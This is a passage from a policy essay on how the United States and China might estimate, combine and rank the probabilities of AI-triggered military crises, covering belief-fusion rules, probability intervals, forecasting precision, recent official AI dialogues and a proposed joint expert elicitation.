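Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The results depend on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

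| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| The same, with both experts judging the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

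Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' numbers, so the pooled Belief falls between theirs. The other rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, so two weak reasons for concern can add up to a stronger one. If the experts' Beliefs are 0.15 and 0.20 and each assigns all the remainder to ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32.

The 4% in the second row shows a serious problem with using Dempster's rule for rare events. With no ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with a 50% prior, so 15% and 20% both count as evidence against the event. If the event had a base rate of 1%, both figures would be evidence for it, and if they were independent, together they would imply a probability of about 81%.

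Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that software caused a false alarm and another is 99% sure that an enemy did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a solar storm. The rule then assigns a probability of 100% to a solar storm, because that is the only cause both consider possible. Aragão and Alcântara (2024) object in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* that the rule can disregard the opinions of equally credible experts, and they propose a replacement.

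Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that no rule is always best. Asking for Belief and Plausibility also still requires experts to quantify something nobody knows. Their answers could be less accurate than probabilities, which people have had more practice estimating. For a crisis panel, the two extra questions seem more useful than the combination rules, because they show what each expert's number is based on, while the rules add another choice that can change the answer tenfold.

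### Probability intervals

An interval gives a lower and an upper limit for a probability. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, explain its appeal with a system that has failed because of one of three components. An expert gives component A a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about B and C. Splitting the remaining 70% equally gives B and C 35% each, which is precise but not based on any knowledge of either. With intervals, the expert can instead give a 70% chance that the cause is B or C, and a chance between 0% and 70% for each.

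The same applies to Sisson's seven ways for a crisis to start. A panel that knew something about software errors and nothing about solar storms could leave the range for solar storms wide instead of drifting toward an equal share of the probability for each of the seven.

Intervals make decisions harder, though, because the best choice can depend on where in the interval the probability lies. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

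| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Bet 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and 67%, and bet 1 above that. Bet 4 can be ruled out because even its best result is worse than the certain 2.35 from bet 5. This test is called interval dominance.

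Bet 6 can also be ruled out, although its range overlaps with those of the remaining bets. Bet 1 has a higher expected gain than bet 6 whenever the chance of heads is below 75%, which it always is here. Comparing the ranges misses this because the top of one range and the bottom of the other assume different chances of heads. The rule that compares options at the same probability each time is called maximality.

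The rules also give different results for bet 5. It isn't the best choice at any single probability, so the E-admissibility rule excludes it. But it has the best worst case, so a cautious player would pick it. Troffaes doesn't say which rule is best, but notes that the worst-case rule usually selects a single option even when the player knows nothing.

### Three pathways with intervals

These rules can be applied to the fault tree's three branches. The intervals below are invented, and the second row now counts only agents that do damage.

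| Pathway | Incidents a year | Chance that one becomes a crisis | Crises a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicle collides or fires | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2% to 10% | 0.004 to 0.04 |
| AI agent disables part of a rival's network | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2% to 10% | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| AI-aided surveillance gives a false warning | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0.00025 to 0.003 |

Uncrewed vehicles are more dangerous than false warnings, because the lowest figure for vehicles is above the highest for warnings.

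The ranges for vehicles and agents overlap, so they don't by themselves show which causes more crises. But if the chance that an incident leads to a crisis depends mainly on how tense relations are, and is the same for both kinds of incident at any given time, then vehicles cause two to eight times as many crises as agents, whatever that chance is. As with the Carnegie study's return on risk reduction, the ranking can be clear even when the absolute level is uncertain. If the chances for the two kinds of incident could vary separately, the ranking would be uncertain too.

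Nothing in the table settles whether agents or false warnings come second. To find out, the two governments would need better data.

The first result is also fragile. Widening the ranges for vehicles and warnings by only 20% at each end would make them overlap, and experts' ranges are usually far too narrow. The table may also omit pathways. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, so even the set of events that need probabilities is uncertain. It proposes inventing adverse scenarios systematically, then having analysts estimate losses and probabilities for each. This would add rows to the table but would not guarantee that the list was complete.

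### Measures that do acceptably in every case

A government can sometimes choose a measure without ranking the risks. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many sets of assumptions and look for an option that performs acceptably under all of them. They then search for assumptions under which it would fail. Barrett and colleagues' comparison of submarine distance with part-time alert is an informal example, since the same measure performed better under both sets of assumptions.

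Suppose three measures are available in the case above. Distance rules would halve the crises caused by uncrewed vehicles. Requiring human approval would prevent 90% of those caused by agents. A hotline would prevent 30% of crises of all three kinds.

| Measure | Crises prevented a year |
|---|---|
| Distance rules | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Human approval | 0.0009 to 0.009 |
| Hotline | 0.0016 to 0.016 |

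Distance rules always beat human approval if the chance of a crisis is the same for both kinds of incident. The hotline can beat distance rules, but only when relations are calm and false warnings are common, and then by at most 0.0007 crises a year. At the other extreme, distance rules are better by 0.0064. A government that wanted to avoid a large mistake would choose distance rules. To check that choice, it should count its own false warnings, because frequent ones could make the hotline better.

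### The case for a single number

Many forecasters think analysts should give a point estimate anyway. A range can hide disagreement. If a panel reports 0.1% to 10% a year, a reader can't tell whether every member gave that range or half said 0.1% and half said 10%.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) also point out, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, that if a probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. For a decision that depends on one event happening once, the range adds nothing to the midpoint.

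A range adds information to a single probability when the risk continues for years. Suppose half of a panel puts the annual risk of a crisis at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 10%. The average, about 5%, is the right figure for next year. Over twenty years, a constant 5% would give a 64% chance of at least one crisis, but averaging the twenty-year chances implied by the two views gives 45%. The range also determines how much the estimate should change after an event. If a crisis happened in the first year, the split panel's estimate should rise to almost 10%, while a panel that was sure of 5% would have no reason to change its estimate.

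Much of the objection to vague estimates concerns verbal ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took as encouraging. Good Judgment's post *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that participants in a company workshop read that phrase as anything from 15% to 75%. It also cites Andrew and Michael Mauboussin's survey of 1,700 people, in which most readings of "a real possibility" ran from about 20% to 80%. Official definitions don't solve the problem. In British intelligence reports, "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%, but Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found that it produced the widest spread of readings of any phrase in a quiz with more than 5,000 participants.

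Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made less precise. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project and rounded each to the middle of a category. They did this with seven categories to match phrases such as "unlikely", with three to match confidence levels, and with two to match verbs such as "we assess". The table gives the median loss, measured by the increase in Brier scores.

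| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding forecasts into seven categories hurt the best forecasters most, because their small distinctions were informative. But in the lowest category, 0% to 14%, where an AI-triggered crisis would usually fall, rounding made superforecasters' median score 32% worse and improved the score for all forecasters by 0.5%. The difference between a 1% and a 5% estimate is therefore worth keeping when it comes from someone with a proven record, and may be noise otherwise. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study didn't test whether anyone can make such distinctions about crises over the next decade.

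### Common ground

A forecast can include both a precise number and a range. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of making forecasts coarser, which a panel doesn't do when it publishes a 2% estimate with a range of 0.3% to 9%. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* also supports quantifying uncertainty, but argues that a probability for an event without precedent differs in kind from the probability that a bridge will collapse.

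Neither side would be satisfied with verbal probabilities alone. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that these are more ambiguous than numerical ones, and experiments have repeatedly found that readers agree more on what a phrase means when its numerical range appears beside it. One set of experiments covered 24 countries and 17 languages, which is encouraging for a text that officials would read in both English and Chinese.

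The remaining dispute is about which number to present first. A decision maker who sees "2%" may ignore the range, while one who sees a Plausibility of 90% may panic about a danger for which there is hardly any evidence. Lohn expects large Plausibility figures to motivate more aggressive policy, and doesn't seem to consider this a drawback. It could be a drawback between rivals, since almost anything Washington doesn't know about a Chinese system raises the Plausibility that the system will fail, and the same is true of Beijing's assessments of American systems.

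## Using the estimates to set US-China priorities

Two governments that disagree about how likely a crisis is may still agree on which kind of crisis to prevent first. Sisson offers three ways to set the order, which can lead to different top priorities: by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, and by how close a technology is to military use.

### Risk, scenario counts and maturity

Risk here means probability multiplied by seriousness. Suppose drone collisions cause a crisis in 1% of years and kill 50 people each time, while a false warning leads to nuclear war in 0.001% of years and kills 100 million. The expected toll is half a death a year from collisions and 1,000 from false warnings. False warnings would be the higher priority even if the estimated probability of nuclear war were 1,000 times too high. But participants in the Carnegie workshops gave estimates of the probability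 of all-out war that differed by far more than a factor of 1,000, and anyone who believed the lowest estimates would put collisions first.

Sisson also lets governments rank by probability alone, which in this example would put collisions first by a factor of 1,000. Whether to multiply by seriousness is a political decision, and it can determine the ranking before anyone consults an expert.

To rank platforms by scenarios, analysts list the ways in which each kind, such as surveillance or cyber systems, could start a crisis, and give priority to the kind with the longest list, without estimating any probabilities. Sisson warns that the lists will be incomplete because people can't foresee every scenario. A list's length also depends on how finely its author divides the scenarios. If one analyst writes "a drone hits a patrol boat" and another writes separate entries for flying, surface and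 underwater drones, drones count three times as much in the second analyst's ranking. The method treats every entry as equally likely, the same mistake people tend to make when they spread probability evenly over a list.

Maturity is easier to check because it depends only on how soon a capability will be ready for use. Judging it still requires forecasts of technical progress, and both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Maturity also measures exposure more than danger, so a targeting system that has been in service for years would rank near the top even if its operators understood its faults well.

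Sun Chenghao thinks that probability can't be calculated, that scenario lists are incomplete, and that ranking technologies by maturity misses immature ones that suddenly come into use. Sun therefore proposes a hybrid approach in which governments deal with mature applications first and keep watching emerging ones. This approach needs a rule for moving an emerging technology up the list, which Sun doesn't give. A possible rule is to move it up once forecasters see a better-than-even chance that either military will field it within two years. Tournaments can score that kind of question, provided the fielding becomes public.

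Sun also proposes that militaries log AI errors by type and impact, and regularly report cases in which a system's decisions differed sharply from what its operators expected. The log would supply some of the missing data without which the probabilities can't be calculated, so Sun seems to object more to today's records than to the calculation.

Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method over another. But the methods err in different ways, so it is reasonable to start with dangers that rank high on all of them. Encounters between drones and crewed ships probably qualify, because they are frequent, can go wrong in many ways and involve equipment already in service. False nuclear warnings rank high mainly because they are so serious.

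### Measures that don't depend on a ranking

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, worries less about the ranking than about finding measures that are technically and politically feasible. In a reply published with Sisson's paper, Kahl recommends "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking whichever danger turned out to be greatest. Among other things, he wants the two countries to:

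- announce peacetime exercises that involve drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems
- agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended
- protect official channels against fake voices and messages
- require a person to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as air intercepts
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

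Some of these deserve the label more than others. A way to verify that the voice on a crisis line is real would be cheap and useful in almost any emergency. Requiring human authorization would prevent some misfires, but a captain might regret the rule if a swarm attacked faster than anyone could approve a response. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how likely misfires are compared with surprise attacks in peacetime, though a rough comparison might be enough.

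Sisson separates governance, which makes crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm once a crisis begins. Preparedness depends less on the ranking of causes, since a working phone line helps whether a drone or a cyber agent caused the crisis. This is probably the best argument for starting with communication while experts disagree about the other priorities.

The first item on Kahl's list is a shared taxonomy of failures and incidents, sorted by Sisson's three criteria of risk, volume and time. The taxonomy would be useful even unsorted, because both countries would count the same events in the same classes. Kahl also wants shared definitions for Sisson's four kinds of government use, but these will be hard to apply because outsiders often can't tell whether an action was accidental or ordered. It would be easier to classify incidents first by what both sides can observe,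 such as a collision, a shot or a disabled network, and add the cause later if anyone establishes it.

### Can ranking risks together reduce mistrust?

In a reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that a technical discussion of the hierarchy would itself be a useful starting point, helping the two sides understand each other and reduce misperceptions. Xiao also calls rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". Sun is more doubtful and writes that even the most sophisticated hierarchy won't bring stability without political trust. If both are right, the two sides need some trust before ranking can help them build more.

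The talks between the two institutions suggest a way out. Edelman, who has worked on them, told Brookings (2026) that they take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Even so, the teams have together produced a pair of glossaries, one of which is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. American experts wrote one and Chinese experts wrote the other, so that each team can see what the other means by a word. Xiao's more recent article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, which is closer to Edelman's view.

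Organizers could test Xiao's claim about misperception by asking each panel to predict the other's ranking of risks before a meeting, and its ranking of a new set of risks afterward. If the second predictions were more accurate, the panels would understand each other better, whether or not they trusted each other more.

### Two panels and three pathways

Suppose two national panels estimate the annual probability of a crisis by three pathways. The numbers are invented.

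| Pathway | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| A: a drone collides or fires | 1% | 0.05% |
| B: an AI agent damages a network | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| C: a false warning | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The panels' estimates differ by a factor of 20 for A and 15 for B. They give the same figure for C, but the first panel ranks it as the least likely pathway and the second ranks it as the most likely. The only ranking they share is that A is more likely than B. If their governments had to choose between those two, they could start with A without settling which panel's numbers were right.

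The choice between A and C is harder because the panels disagree about which pathway is riskier, but A looks like the safer choice. Suppose the governments can adopt only one measure, and it would halve the risk on whichever pathway they choose. If they choose A and the second panel is right, they give up 0.025 percentage points of risk reduction a year compared with choosing C. If they choose C and the first panel is right, they give up 0.45 points a year compared with choosing A.

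The second panel could fairly object that this comparison favors whoever gives the bigger numbers, so a panel could win by exaggerating. But comparing each panel's estimates only with its own other estimates gives the same answer here. By either panel's estimates, A achieves at least half as much as the best choice, while C might achieve only a tenth as much. Multiplying all of a panel's estimates by ten wouldn't change those fractions.

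Pooling the estimates also puts A first, at 0.53% with an arithmetic mean and 0.22% with a geometric mean. B is second with the arithmetic mean (0.16%, against 0.1% for C), but C is second with the geometric mean (0.1%, against 0.08% for B).

The two panels agree that A is more likely than B, but they could still disagree about which is the greater risk. The first panel thinks A is 3.3 times as likely as B, and the second thinks it is 2.5 times as likely. If a type B crisis were three times as serious as a type A crisis, the first panel would still put A first, but the second would put B first. If it were five times as serious, both would put B first. The panels therefore need to discuss seriousness separately from likelihood, and they may find it the more political question.

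The shared order is also weak evidence that A is more likely than B, because two panels that ranked three pathways at random would agree on the order of at least one pair five times out of six. Sisson's seven initiators form 21 pairs, and random rankings would agree on ten or eleven of them on average. They would agree on 17 or more only about 3% of the time. Agreement at that level would be a much better basis for a joint decision, though it would not prove the ranking right.

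### Why real panels might not give honest numbers

Because the most useful test results are classified, a panel with access to them couldn't explain its estimates to the other side, and a panel without access would be guessing. Either way, the two sides would have little evidence to discuss, and discussion is supposed to improve the estimates.

Governments also have reasons to bias their answers. If the top-ranked pathway is the one that will face limits, a country that leads in drones would want drones ranked low. Scoring forecasts against outcomes can't deter this, because most of the questions will never be resolved. One check is to ask each panel how much of the risk comes from each country's systems failing. If the American panel attributed 80% to Chinese systems and the Chinese panel attributed 80% to American ones, at least one would be wrong. Neither would necessarily be lying, since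 people know their own safeguards better than their rival's. Estimates that go against a panel's own interest are more credible.

Rivals can use each other's published estimates as accusations. If a Chinese panel estimated a 1% annual chance that a Chinese drone would cause a crisis, American officials could quote the number in the next argument about the South China Sea and, after a real collision, say that Beijing had known the danger. Panelists who foresaw this would give very low numbers or refuse to give any. Publishing only a ranking of the pathways by likelihood, without the probabilities, would reduce the problem.

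Few of the existing estimates come from Chinese experts. Even the 2024 survey of nuclear specialists included hardly anyone from East Asia. Officials in Beijing could reasonably dismiss a ranking from such a group as foreign.

Finally, AI is hard to observe from outside. Kahl calls this a double problem of distinguishability. The same software may run on military and civilian networks, and even among military platforms it is extremely hard to tell which drones or satellites use AI. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, similarly compares AI to computers or the internal combustion engine rather than missiles. Neither country can count the other's AI systems the way it can count missile silos by satellite, so neither can check the rates that go into a fault tree.

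### What joint assessments with Russia changed

Americans and Russians have assessed threats together before. In 2009 the EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, published a study of Iran's nuclear and missile programs by technical experts from both countries. The experts judged that Iran might need six to eight years to build a missile that could carry a one-ton nuclear warhead 2,000 kilometers. They also thought that the missile defenses Washington planned for Poland and the Czech Republic would not reliably protect Europe.

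That September, President Obama dropped the plan in favor of defenses against shorter-range missiles. His administration's conclusions were similar to the study's, but it cited its own intelligence and new technology, so it is hard to say how much the study mattered. The two governments had agreed in July to analyze missile threats together, and they went on arguing about missile defense for years.

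In 2011 Harvard's Belfer Center and a Russian institute that studies the United States and Canada published a joint assessment of nuclear terrorism. The contributors included a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces and a former CIA officer. They called the threat urgent, described how terrorists might steal or build a bomb, and recommended closer cooperation on securing nuclear material. They stated their main conclusions in words rather than as an overall probability. By the end of 2014, amid the dispute over Russia's annexation of Crimea, Moscow had ended most of that cooperation despite the shared assessment of the danger.

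Both studies concerned a danger from a third party, so neither side had to reveal how its own weapons fail or blame the other for the risk. The nearest equivalent for the United States and China would be a third party that uses AI to provoke a crisis between them, for instance by feeding false data to one side's warning system. The two panels could start with that risk and learn to work together before they estimate how likely each other's drones are to fail. They would still have to discuss which warning systems a third party could fool, but could do so in general terms.

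### Agreements without probabilities

Washington and Moscow reduced some nuclear dangers without estimating them together. Their 1971 agreement on the risk of nuclear war required each country to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, of unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, and of signs of interference with those systems. Both countries had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

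In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow to pass on notices like these. Neither text contains a probability. The negotiators needed a list of frightening events and a way to report them, and both sides could write the list from experience.

The 1971 agreement also required a government to report an unidentified object on its screens before it knew what the object was. An agreement on AI could likewise require a report whenever an uncrewed vehicle did something its operators couldn't explain, without anyone having to prove that software was the cause.

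But notification only works if the message reaches the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about its 1995 scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The list was also easier to write for nuclear weapons, which are few and closely guarded. AI is spreading into most military equipment, so reporting every fault would make the important reports hard to spot. The two governments therefore have more use for a ranking than their predecessors did, at least to decide what deserves an urgent call.

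### Official contacts up to December 2026

Official talks on AI began after Presidents Biden and Xi announced in November 2023 that their governments would discuss its risks. Delegations met in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI, while the Chinese focused on US export controls, and nothing followed, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted saying so publicly.

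When President Trump met China's leader in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but they didn't discuss it in depth, according to CNAS (2026). The two leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

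During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides announced a regular dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what kinds of incident would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's announcement calls it AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

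After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said at one point that this covered "any military decisions" by AI, and at another that it covered only the launch of major military operations. A drone that rams a patrol boat would fall under the first version but probably not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders could return to it in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

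So far the two governments have in effect set priorities by how serious an incident would be. They started with nuclear use, moved on to major operations and have announced nothing specific about encounters between drones and ships. This approach requires no probability estimates, but it leaves out the incidents that are probably most frequent.

There are also limits to what either country will agree to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both countries declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). However, China's stated position calls for "tiered and categorized management" of military AI, which requires some way to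 decide what belongs in the top tier.

### Steps of a joint elicitation

A joint elicitation could begin outside government, because the official dialogue grew out of trade talks and its participants don't run the militaries' tests. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes an official version with shared definitions, routine exchange of information, incident notification and reviews afterward. It would be modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for the smaller step of standing ties between technical experts in the two governments. A ranking exercise would fit either plan.

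1. Each team writes definitions of about ten pathways in its own language, and the teams reconcile them. They define each pathway by what an outsider could observe.
2. Each country chooses ten panelists. Half know how AI systems fail, and half know how leaders and armed forces behave in a crisis. A facilitator from a third country runs the process.
3. The panelists answer seed questions that both sides can check. For example, they might predict how often a publicly available model will misidentify ships in photographs that neither team has seen.
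4. The panels meet separately. Each panelist privately ranks the pathways, then estimates how many times as likely each one is as a drone collision, and only then gives probabilities with ranges. They also say whose systems are likelier to fail.
5. The panels exchange rankings and reasons, and each corrects what it thinks the other has wrong about its systems.
6. Everyone estimates again in private. The facilitator reports the pairs that both panels put in the same order in both rounds, along with any pathway on which they differ sharply. The probabilities stay sealed unless both sides agree to release them.
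7. The panels repeat the exercise every year and after any serious incident.

Others have suggested parts of this. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes that one country share its analysis of specific systems and let the other comment on or correct it. Chinese scholars have proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Parallel exercises are probably easier to arrange, since neither country has to show the other how it makes decisions.

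If the panel asks for a ranking before it asks for probabilities, a cautious government can take part without giving any numbers, and the ranking alone can be useful. But the estimates will be poor unless each side discloses something about its own systems.

| Subject | What each side would disclose | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Close encounters involving uncrewed vehicles | Yearly count for each sea area | Routes and missions |
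| Errors in recognizing targets | A rough band, such as fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Test data and code |
| Authority to fire | Which peacetime decisions need a person | Wartime rules |
| False warnings of attack | Yearly count | How the sensors work |
| AI agents on foreign networks | Whether agents may alter anything without approval | Targets and tools |

Encounter counts are the easiest to disclose because both sides see the same encounters and can check each other's numbers. Disclosing false warnings also has a precedent, as the United States released yearly figures until the mid-1980s. A rough range for error rates would be enough to rank pathways whose estimates are far apart, but not ones that differ by a factor of two or three.

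The last row is the hardest because governments seldom admit to operations on foreign networks, and neither the United States nor China is likely to describe its rules for them. The panels might have to estimate that pathway without official information and give it a very wide range.

Cryptography might help the United States and China compare some of their secret counts. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could learn which of them was richer without revealing what either was worth. Extensions of his method would let each government enter its yearly numbers of drone collisions and false warnings and learn only whose combined total was larger. But neither government could tell whether the other had entered true numbers.
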